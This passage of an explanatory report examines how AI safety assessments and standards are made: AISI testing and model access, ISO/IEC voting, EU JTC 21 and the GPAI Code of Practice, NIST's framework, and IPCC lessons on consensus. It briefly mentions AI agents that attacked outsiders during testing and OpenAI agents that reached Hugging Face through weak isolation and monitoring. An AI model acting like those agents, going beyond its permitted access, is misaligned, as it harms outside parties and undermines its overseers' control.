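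The letter gave two officials' judgement, based on evidence they could only partly check, so it was less like a laboratory report than AISI's other publications. A panel like Bengio's would have added more opinions, but it would have had the same trouble checking the underlying figures.

### Companies and governments can refuse access

In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* quotes the Cabinet Office's response, which said that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier. The response didn't directly address the claim that Anthropic had withheld its model.

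The American government asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI, then dropped the request in October. AISI's budget and expertise could do little to overcome such a request, because Britain cannot compel an American company to provide an unreleased model. Access can also differ between agencies of the same government. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's testing institute could use Mythos Preview, while the American agency responsible for civilian cyber defence could not.

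Voluntary access can bias the evidence even if no company interferes with a test. An institute may worry that it will lose access to a developer's next model if its report embarrasses the developer. Developers with the most capable unreleased systems can refuse to take part, whereas DeepSeek cannot stop CAISI from downloading its published weights. Public reports may therefore be most complete for the models that are easiest to examine.

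### Joint tests by several institutes

If two institutes get different scores for the same model, they may have measured different things. The international network of institutes has run the same kinds of tests in several countries to find out how much this matters. In its first exercise, in November 2024, teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, ability in several languages, and whether it made up facts about a text it was given. They found that small differences in method could change the results.

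A later exercise, which AISI described in July 2025, extended this work to agents that might leak sensitive information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks. Its purpose was to improve the testing methods rather than to rank the models. Agents are harder to compare because each team can give them different tools, amounts of time and numbers of attempts. Teams also worked in different languages, so a lower score could result from the model's weakness in a language or from a poor translation of the task.

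This consensus is more limited than the one Bengio's panel seeks. The institutes try to agree on how to measure something before they know the results, so a government has less opportunity to bargain over unwelcome ones. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. When it met in Seoul in July 2026, it was still working on best practice and open questions, so differences between published scores may still reflect differences between the testers.

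### How government tests compare with academic ones

Academic researchers usually get a model when everyone else does, with its safeguards on, but AISI can warn a developer about a problem before release and check the developer's own assessment. For example, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that Astra reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which includes attacking hardened targets in new ways when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy tested a similar ability, so outsiders no longer had to rely entirely on the company's word.

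Government tests are harder to replicate than academic studies. Repeating the Zero Energy test would require the simulated network and OpenAI's models without their cyber safeguards. AISI has released much of its testing software, including Inspect, which universities and companies use, so others can reproduce its general methods more easily than its most important results. It also publishes some work in journals, including a study in *Science* of how AI systems persuade people, which had more than 76,000 participants. But the Zero Energy report lists only AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team as its author, so readers don't know which individuals are responsible for it.

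Parliament also provides scrutiny, but slowly. In a letter to de Zoete of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

Academics can have strong opinions and financial interests, but a government institute's sponsor also makes policy. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on AI safety in 2027, and AISI is drafting the standards he wants them to discuss, so its staff help both to measure the danger and to design the response. They have disclosed results that reflect badly on AISI, including the router error and the agents that attacked outsiders. It would be harder for them to publish a finding that undermined the prime minister's main proposal, and no outside reviewer could make them do it.

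## Standards and codes of practice written by committee

AISI can publish a result without anyone else's agreement, but a standards committee cannot publish anything until enough of its members have voted for it. In ISO and IEC, national standards bodies such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany cast the votes. The two organisations develop their AI standards through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. A national body can join a committee as a participating member, which must vote, or as an observer, which may attend meetings and comment.

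### How a draft becomes an ISO/IEC standard

The current directives from ISO/IEC (2026) take a standard through six main stages.

| Stage | What happens | What the draft needs to move on |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposal** | A national body or another eligible party proposes a standard | Two thirds of the participating members that vote, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| **Preparation** | A working group of experts writes a working draft | Consensus in the group |
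| **Committee** | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, and the committee must respond to every comment | Consensus among participating members, in the chair's judgement |
| **Enquiry** | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | A two-part majority |
| **Approval** | All national bodies vote on a final draft over 6 weeks | The same two-part majority |
| **Publication** | Staff correct errors and publish within 6 weeks | – |

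A draft that passes the enquiry vote and needs no technical changes skips the approval stage. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can ask for one extension of up to a year.

Under the directives, the committee's leaders also decide case by case whether an objector matters enough to prevent consensus. The formal definition leaves open who decides this. The leaders must hear the objectors and try in good faith to satisfy them, but sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and the leaders can record it and carry on. The objectors can then appeal. At this stage a committee chair has about as much power as Bengio has over the International AI Safety Report, but unlike Bengio's report, the chair's draft still has to win a vote in which the chair has no say.

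To pass that vote, a draft must meet two conditions:

- At least two thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour.
- No more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

According to ISO's guide to voting, the one-quarter test includes votes from countries that had no part in developing the standard. Abstentions don't count in either test, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

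Suppose all 30 participating members of a committee vote, 21 for a draft and 9 against, and 4 other national bodies vote for it. The draft meets the two-thirds test, with 21 of the 30 members (70%) in favor. But it fails because 9 of the 34 total votes (26.5%) are negative, and the limit is a quarter. If one of the nine objectors had sent no technical comments, its vote would not have counted, and the draft would have passed with 8 negative votes out of 33 (24.2%). It would also have passed if two more national bodies from outside the committee had voted yes, because 9 out of 36 is exactly a quarter.

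When only participating members vote, the one-quarter test is stricter because it requires 75% in favour. The two-thirds test matters when many outside countries support a draft that the committee's own members dislike. A minority of just over a quarter can stop a standard, a much stronger form of dissent than the footnote that Bengio's advisers could add in 2024.

A failed vote often leads to bargaining. In September 2007, national bodies rejected ISO/IEC DIS 29500, a draft standard based on Microsoft's format for office documents. They then met to resolve the comments and had 30 days to change their votes. According to Quality Digest, 75% of the participating members eventually voted in favour, and only 14% of all votes were negative. The comments may have improved the draft, but the final figures don't show whether countries changed their votes because their technical objections had been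 met or for other reasons.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. Such a system consists of policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews. An organisation that follows the standard can hire an auditor to certify that it does. Anthropic obtained this certification in January 2025.

The certificate shows that an organisation has a process for managing its AI risks and follows it, but not that any particular model is safe, because the standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on dangerous capabilities. Two companies might use the same recruitment software, which ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men. If both measure the bias, put someone in charge of it and record a decision, they could both keep their certificates, even if one withdraws the software and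 the other decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee on AI standards, acknowledged that standards bodies tend to focus on processes more than outcomes, which makes an outcome harder to enforce. His comments appear in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, said more bluntly that a company can tick all the boxes "and then the harm may still be there".

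Certifying a model as safe isn't currently a realistic alternative to certifying a company's processes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. A process certificate misleads buyers only if they mistake it for a test result, and the standard behind it stays useful when a company replaces its model every few months. Some failures are also failures of process. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face partly because of weak isolation and monitoring, which a good management system should catch.

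The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to have a quality management system, and the EU decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough to meet this requirement. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in their objective and in what they mean by "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A biased recruitment tool that never lost its maker a customer or led to a lawsuit might be a small risk under the ISO definition but a large one under the Act.

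According to slides for BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 covers the legal compliance strategy that the Act requires. Europe therefore had to write its own standard.

### The European committee and its members

The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. In 2023 the European Commission asked them to write standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity, and in 2025 it amended the request to match the final AI Act. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

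National standards bodies appoint most of JTC 21's experts. Four organisations that receive EU funding represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they have no vote and do not write the text.

Nobody has published a complete list of members with their employers, so the balance of interests is in dispute. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who said they were involved:

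| Group | People | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The Commission told the group in January 2025 that industry was still the majority. A year later, it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This figure came from a questionnaire that one of the committee's own task groups had launched in March 2025.

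The two counts are hard to reconcile. Even if everyone in the "others" row belonged to the Commission's four categories, those categories would cover only 65 of the 143 people, or 45%. But if seven of the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, the share would pass half. The samples also differ, and either could be unrepresentative, because one consists of people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn and the other of people who answered a questionnaire. The Commission did not give a response rate, and the results are on a platform that the public cannot access.

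Consultants are the main problem with both counts because they don't have to declare publicly who pays them. Several people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies use consultants, or their own branches in several countries, to join more than one national delegation. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries whose similar opinions looked like consensus until it turned out that they all had the same line manager. These accounts come from critics and don't show how often this happens. If it is common, counting countries overstates how widely the members agree.

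Having a text ready helps a company more than having more people. Shrishak explained that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can submit it and frame the discussion. A standard closer to that policy requires fewer changes from the company.

Smaller organisations have some influence. Small Business Standards, the EU-funded body for small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, and it contributed to the first finished standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission also reasonably argues that the work needs people who build AI systems. It chose not to apply the strict conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert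 groups, because they would exclude every AI provider. But publishing the participants' employers and clients would exclude nobody, so this argument doesn't justify keeping them secret.

CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in an April 2026 letter that the EU's highest court had ruled only on finished standards and had not settled the question of minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). On 27 November she asked the Commission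 to make the process more transparent, as the title of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) indicates.

### Why the European standards ran late

The Commission's original deadline for the standards was April 2025. Its staff reviewed all the drafts that February and found substantial problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

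Part of the delay arose because the legislators had left a political question to a technical committee that works by consensus. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters engineers can test, such as whether a toy catches fire. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and it requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable" without saying how much discrimination that allows.

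Members also wanted different kinds of text. Hallensleben said that global companies have an interest in keeping European standards close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements. The Commission wanted precise requirements and reproducible tests. Its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 was probably right in law, but it ruled out the quickest compromise and meant more drafting.

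In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts who were already active to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They wanted the standards to be available by the last quarter of 2026. The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. A small group can write faster, but one company can dominate it more easily, and organisations with one overworked expert are less likely to have a seat in it.

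The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, on quality management. It went out for public comment on 30 October 2025, and the formal vote closed on 11 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October. On 2 December, the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) still described it as the first and mentioned no others. Standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are due to follow, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026).

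EN 18286 covers legal duties that ISO/IEC 42001 left out, but it has the same basic limit because it is still about how a provider organises its work. The standards that might cover the AI systems themselves in more detail are still missing.

JTC 21 was not slow compared with other European standards committees. EN 18286 took a little over three years from the Commission's first request, while the average European standard takes six, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed to cut the average to four years. Legislators set a timetable for the AI Act that an ordinary standards committee was unlikely to meet.

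The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) names the delayed standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts to August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. This removes an incentive for companies that dislike the rules to postpone them by arguing for longer in committee.

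### A framework that one agency writes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Department of Commerce that houses CAISI, consults widely but doesn't hold a vote. Congress told it in 2020 to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST asked for information in 2021, published two full drafts in 2022 and held public workshops. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations, and its staff decided how to respond to them. NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, about 18 months after the work began.

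NIST's framework sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. An organisation assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where and how it uses a system, measures the risks it has found, and then decides which to treat first. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework describes a process and doesn't set a level of safety. NIST could have set thresholds without anyone's consent, so consensus voting can't be the only reason that standards avoid them. NIST lacked evidence on where to put them, and a single threshold would hardly suit both a chatbot and a program that sorts loan applications.

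NIST used the same method for its generative AI profile, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The April 2024 draft listed more than 400 suggested actions, and the final version, published three months later, had just over 200. A voting committee would probably have taken much longer to make this cut. The shorter list is easier to use but may leave out precautions that somebody needed, so it is harder to say whether the cut was an improvement.

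In March 2025 NIST began an experiment that combines the two methods. Its staff collect ideas from anyone who wants to contribute, write a preliminary text called a "zero draft", and offer it to a standards organisation, which can develop it through the usual consensus process. The first topics included the documentation of AI models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. This addresses the problem of the empty page that Shrishak described. People who cannot spend years in committee meetings can still influence the starting text, and the committee has less to write. However, NIST does the framing instead, and a committee under time pressure may accept choices that it would have debated if it had started from scratch.

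Having one author lets NIST work quickly, but it also makes a document easier for politicians to change. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to revise the framework and remove its references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of these deletions is a technical correction. A government that wanted them made to an ISO standard would have needed the support of other countries, but NIST answers to the department that would carry out the plan.

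### Four versions of the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act treats general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. The EU wanted detailed guidance for these models before any standard could be ready, so the Commission's AI Office organised a code of practice that companies could choose to sign. Nearly 1,000 participants commented, including AI developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups, but 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The process was therefore closer to that of the International AI Safety Report than to that of an ISO committee.

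The report and the code also shared people. Bengio chaired the code's working group on technical measures against risk, and one of his vice-chairs, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the report's 2025 edition. This overlap probably helped the code reflect current research, but it also means that agreement between the two documents partly reflects the views of the same few experts.

The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. They missed the deadline of 2 May, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. Anyone can compare the versions, which is rare for a document of this kind. Three changes show how differently a commitment can fare:

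| Subject | First draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Large-scale discrimination** | On the main list of systemic risks | On a list of further risks that developers may consider | Not among the four risks that developers must always assess, but they must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for others |
| **Copyright in datasets from third parties** | Developers check the data before signing a contract | Developers make reasonable efforts to find out how the supplier collected it | No separate measure |
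| **Protection of staff who report problems** | A measure on whistleblowing | A separate commitment not to retaliate | One sign of a healthy risk culture, within a broader commitment |

Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination was removed from this list and later partly restored. A developer must now consider it but can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. The copyright measure was weakened and then removed.

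The protection for staff is harder to judge because it moved. It is now part of Commitment 8, which requires developers to define who is responsible for managing risk, give those people enough resources and promote a healthy risk culture, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). A promise not to retaliate is firmer when it stands alone than when it is one of several signs of a good culture. The safety part of the code went from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final text, but that drop exaggerates the change because it came largely from the chairs merging some of them.

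The Commission's study appeared 15 months after the code and focused on how developers should interpret Commitment 8. It found that the measure on responsibilities, which distinguishes risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, most needed clarification. Loose wording like this can help people with different interests accept a text, but somebody has to settle its meaning later, with far less outside scrutiny.

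### The complaints from both sides

In April 2025 the lobbying watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that the developers of general-purpose models had privileged access. The chairs held separate workshops with the developers, while most other participants attended large online meetings where they submitted questions through an app and voted on which should be answered. Reporters Without Borders had left the process in March because it thought the code neglected the public's right to reliable information.

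Developers complained that the chairs had asked for too much. Meta refused to sign the final code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

The reasons for the workshops had been public since the Commission planned the process in 2024. Developers would have to carry out the code, so the chairs needed to discuss its details with them, and the other participants were to receive minutes. The chairs answered both camps mostly through the drafts. They presented these as unfinished attempts to reconcile the submissions with the Act, and invited further objections.

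This is a reasonable defence of talking to developers, but a weaker defence of the unequal format. A developer could explain in conversation why a measure was unworkable and answer the chairs' doubts, while a civil society group with an equally technical argument had to hope that its question got enough votes. The excluded participants can read what the developers said in the minutes, but by then it is too late to reply in the room.

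The opposite complaints also don't show that the chairs found a fair middle, since complaining may win either side concessions in the next draft, whatever the current one looks like. The dispute over whether the code matches the Act is also unresolved. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that Anjinho opened an inquiry into possible gaps between the two, including on how developers report energy consumption.

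### What a comparison of drafts can prove

Comparing the four versions shows that a commitment changed and roughly when, but not who caused the change. For example, removing the copyright measure suited developers, who had objected to checking other people's data. But the chairs may also have decided that the Act, which requires developers to have a copyright policy, gave them no basis for the extra duty.

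Comparing requests with results would provide better evidence. A researcher could list everything that developers and civil society groups asked for after the second draft. If the chairs had granted 60% of one side's requests and 20% of the other's, that would suggest unequal influence, although one side might have made more modest requests or better arguments. The comparison should include the developers' defeats as well as their victories. For example, fundamental rights partly returned in the final text after members of the European Parliament and civil society groups protested against the third draft.

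Some influence never appears in such a comparison. A chair who expects a company to refuse to sign may leave a measure out of the first draft, and a company that successfully defends an existing sentence produces no change in the text. The starting text matters most here, as it does in JTC 21.

NIST leaves the best record for this kind of research because it published both the drafts of its framework and the comments, so readers can match a change to the organisations that asked for it. The code's drafts are public, but many of the submissions are not. JTC 21 leaves the poorest record. Outsiders can compare the October 2025 consultation draft of EN 18286 with the final version, but the working group had made most of its choices by then, and the Commission says it must refuse access to the minutes.

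## What studies of climate assessments show about consensus and accuracy

Researchers can follow a text from draft to approval much more closely at the IPCC, the climate panel that the United Nations set up in 1988, than at JTC 21, whose records are mostly closed. The IPCC's first report came out in 1990, so it has a longer record than any AI assessment, and some of its projections are old enough to compare with the observed climate.

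### From outline to approved summary

Governments first approve an outline of each report, and some of the bargaining starts there. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" at this stage, according to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, which draws on observations of IPCC meetings from 2014 to 2022.

Governments and other organisations then nominate experts. The IPCC's Bureau, which oversees the work, selects authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). The authors join one of three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it (mitigation).

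The authors write the chapters, but the drafts go through two rounds of outside review, and the authors must respond to every comment. *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency* reports 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments, or about 250 comments per author. Governments comment on the second draft and on a draft of the short "summary for policymakers", the only part most officials will read.

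Governments accept the long report as a whole, but they approve its summary line by line. This usually takes a week:

1. The chair opens a sentence for discussion, delegates ask for changes, and the authors suggest wording.
2. If a few delegations are still unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many are, they go to a "contact group", which two delegates lead, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
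3. The sentence passes when nobody asks for the floor.
4. If no wording satisfies everyone, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

Delegates seldom want the summary to name their country as a dissenter, so they usually prefer to have their dissent recorded in the minutes. The rules also allow formal minority reports, but according to Hulme's *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, hardly anyone uses them.

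Bommasani writes that scientists can veto any change that doesn't reflect the scientific consensus. De Pryck describes a weaker power. Governments that change a statement without the authors' consent must be prepared for severe criticism, but the authors are under strong pressure to compromise. In 2014, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, and the philosopher John Broome recalled that they became more cooperative only when its authors threatened to resign. A veto over changes is therefore better at blocking false statements than at preventing the deletion of true ones.

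IPCC authors also use calibrated uncertainty language, a fixed scale that ties words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "more likely than not" means more than 50%. They use a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, to rate the evidence and agreement behind a finding. In 2007, the IPCC called it likely that intense tropical cyclones had become more active in some regions since 1970, but only more likely than not that humans had contributed. Readers don't always understand these words as intended, but authors who use the scale have to decide roughly what they mean. The 2026 International AI Safety Report has no such scale, so readers can interpret phrases like "sufficiently likely" very differently.

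### The missing ice

The best-known case of understated risk is the sea-level projection in the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report of 2007. The report's summary projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. This range included the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers, and melting at the surface of the ice sheets, all of which scientists could calculate reasonably well. The report assumed that ice would keep flowing from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea at about the rate observed at the time.

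That assumption was already in doubt. Parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres, had been changing much faster than the models predicted. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) complained that the upper end of the range was lower than in the IPCC's previous report, from 2001. The published range had narrowed even though scientists had become less sure about the ice. The summary did mention that the ice sheets might contribute more, but policymakers tend to remember the numbers.

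Oppenheimer and colleagues blamed the drive for consensus, because authors who disagree about one process can still agree on an estimate that leaves it out, and everyone else then uses that estimate as a reference point. They found the same problem in the treatment of carbon stored in frozen soils. They also pointed to the ozone layer assessments before 1985, which generally played down chemical reactions that turned out to cause the Antarctic ozone hole.

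A January 2008 letter, summarised in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several statements in this account misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Several of the 2007 report's authors also said in interviews that they had made the best judgement they could with the information they had.

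*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) describes three options that the IPCC's authors had. They could have used the existing ice-sheet models with a warning, published several rough estimates side by side, or presented their range as a probable lower bound. Each option would have told readers more about the danger. But the literature on rough estimates was just emerging, and some important papers missed the IPCC's deadline. These later estimates of sea-level rise were as high as two metres.

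Lateness therefore explains part of the omission, and consensus probably explains another part. The authors made the choice themselves before the governments met, so diplomats were not involved.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Brysse and colleagues thought the ice sheet case was part of a wider pattern. They proposed that scientists tend to "err on the side of least drama", demanding more evidence for alarming conclusions than for reassuring ones. They suggested that this tendency comes mainly from scientific values such as restraint and objectivity, and that outside criticism reinforces it.

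Their example of such criticism is from 1992, when NASA scientists measured very high levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic and warned that an ozone hole might open that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The conservative press accused NASA of crying wolf. An unnamed NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An ozone hole did form over the Arctic in 2011, after an unusually long cold spell.

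Brysse and colleagues also reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with observations. The main results point in both directions:

| Projection | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 1990 report | Rose by less than the middle projection | Too high |
| Global temperature, 1990 report | Rose by less than projected | Too high |
| Global temperature, the next three reports taken together | Rose about as projected | Little or none |
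| Sea level, 2001 report: under 2 mm a year | Rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Arctic summer sea ice, models in the 2007 report | Shrank faster than in any of the models | Too low |

The results for sea level are the strongest. Skeptical Science, a website that answers climate sceptics, quotes a later estimate that seas rose 3.2 mm a year from 1993 to 2011, with a margin of error of 0.5 mm. Even the bottom of that range, 2.7 mm, is 35% above the IPCC's best estimate of 2.0 mm. Researchers have put the excess at "more than 50%", 60% and about 80%. These figures all describe one failure, because the researchers were measuring nearly the same rise over overlapping years.

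The general claim about scientists is harder to support. Brysse and colleagues concluded that the studies they reviewed contained no evidence of exaggerated IPCC predictions, although one of those studies had found that the 1990 report projected too much warming. They also looked at only a few quantities, mainly from the physical science, where quantities are easiest to check. Michael Oppenheimer co-wrote both the Brysse paper and the 2007 article, so the two are not independent.

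The study also can't separate the effect of consensus from that of ordinary scientific caution. That would require comparing IPCC projections with those that individual scientists made at the same time from the same evidence. If individuals understated the risk just as much, an assessment written by one person would be no better. Brysse and colleagues suspected that caution is stronger in groups, but they left the question for further research.

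In interviews, Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, said that scientists' best guesses about several climate scenarios were more severe than the ones in the IPCC's report. Neil Harris, who had contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities. If they were right, the IPCC's reports were milder than its scientists' own views. But these are two people's impressions, and nobody had recorded the scientists' private estimates beforehand.

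### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

The same 2007 assessment also seriously overstated the threat to the Himalayan glaciers. A passage quoted by The Independent stated that they were receding faster than any others and that, if warming continued, the likelihood of their disappearing by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" was "very high". The claim stood for almost three years, until the IPCC (2010) admitted in a January statement that it rested on "poorly substantiated estimates".

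The IPCC authors took the claim about Himalayan glacier melt from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had not based it on peer-reviewed research, according to Sustainability Matters' *Glaciologist responds to doubts over Himalayan melt* (2010). IPCC rules allowed them to use such reports, but only after reviewing "the quality and validity of each source". They did not review this one properly, and two rounds of outside review did not correct the mistake. A fixed vocabulary for probability doesn't help in such a case, because somebody still has to check that the evidence justifies the term chosen.

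The error appeared in a 938-page volume on impacts and again in a technical summary. Governments do not approve either text line by line. The assessment's final Synthesis Report, which condensed all three volumes, projected that glaciers would lose mass faster during the century but gave no date for their disappearance. Reviewers therefore missed the claim in a long chapter, but it did not reach the pages that received the most attention. India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, dismissed the claim in 2010 as having no scientific evidence behind it. Indian delegates would have had good reason to challenge it in a summary they had to approve.

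Specialists argued at length about the ice-sheet range and settled on one that was too cautious, while the glacier date probably went uncorrected because hardly anyone with the right knowledge looked at it closely. More review would have helped with the glacier date, but it might have made the ice-sheet range even more cautious.

In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. A committee of 12 experts under Harold Shapiro, a Princeton economist, reported that August. In the InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010), the committee recommended:

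- a stronger management structure
- openness about how the IPCC chooses authors and which kinds of scientific information it considers
- a plan for responding quickly to crises
- more consistency between the working groups in how they describe uncertainty.

PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) reports that the committee wanted the IPCC to give more room to alternative views. The committee also found procedural weaknesses that kept the IPCC from reliably identifying errors, according to Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*.

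The committee reviewed the procedures and not the science, so its report doesn't show how many other errors there were. Shapiro noted that the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had examined the volume on impacts and found problems, but none that affected the assessment's key findings.

### What governments removed in 2014

In April 2014, delegations from about 195 countries met in Berlin to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation, which condensed more than 2,000 pages into 33. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, and a colleague were responsible for the section on international cooperation. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken* (Stavins, 2014) describes first-hand what happened to that section.

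Delegates turned to the section at about ten o'clock on the last Friday evening and soon refused to discuss it in the full session. The co-chairs sent it to a contact group with a two-hour limit. Several of the group's members, perhaps most, said they were also negotiators in the UN climate talks that led to the Paris Agreement. They objected to any text that might weaken their position there. The group removed almost 75% of the section, including nearly all the explanations and examples. Some sentences were cut after only one or two countries objected. The full session approved the rest at about three in the morning.

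Stavins blamed the procedure, not the delegates, because negotiators had to approve a review of research on their own negotiations. In a follow-up published in Resources, *Understanding the IPCC*, he explained that governments had not questioned the scientific validity of the text they deleted.

The co-chairs largely confirmed his account in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They replied that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the underlying chapters and technical summary had not changed. Anyone can therefore still read what the governments cut. The authors' agreement is less reassuring, because people who accept a short text at one in the morning, when the alternative may be no text, haven't necessarily endorsed it as a fair summary.

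### A comparison of drafts with approved text

The Berlin section was not typical. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, compared the drafts that governments received with the approved versions of eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. All eight became longer, by between 17% and 53%. The authors also counted the words in passages that were politically sensitive:

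| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature (2013) | 132 | 217 |
| Apparent pause in warming (2013) | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative carbon emissions (2013) | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts (2014) | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation (2014) | 677 | 233 |
| Box on the climate treaty's main objective, synthesis report (2014) | 156 | 0 |

The mitigation summary also lost three figures that showed greenhouse gas emissions with countries grouped by region or income. This count puts the cut to the cooperation section at 66% rather than 75%, probably because Mach and colleagues started from an earlier draft than Stavins did.

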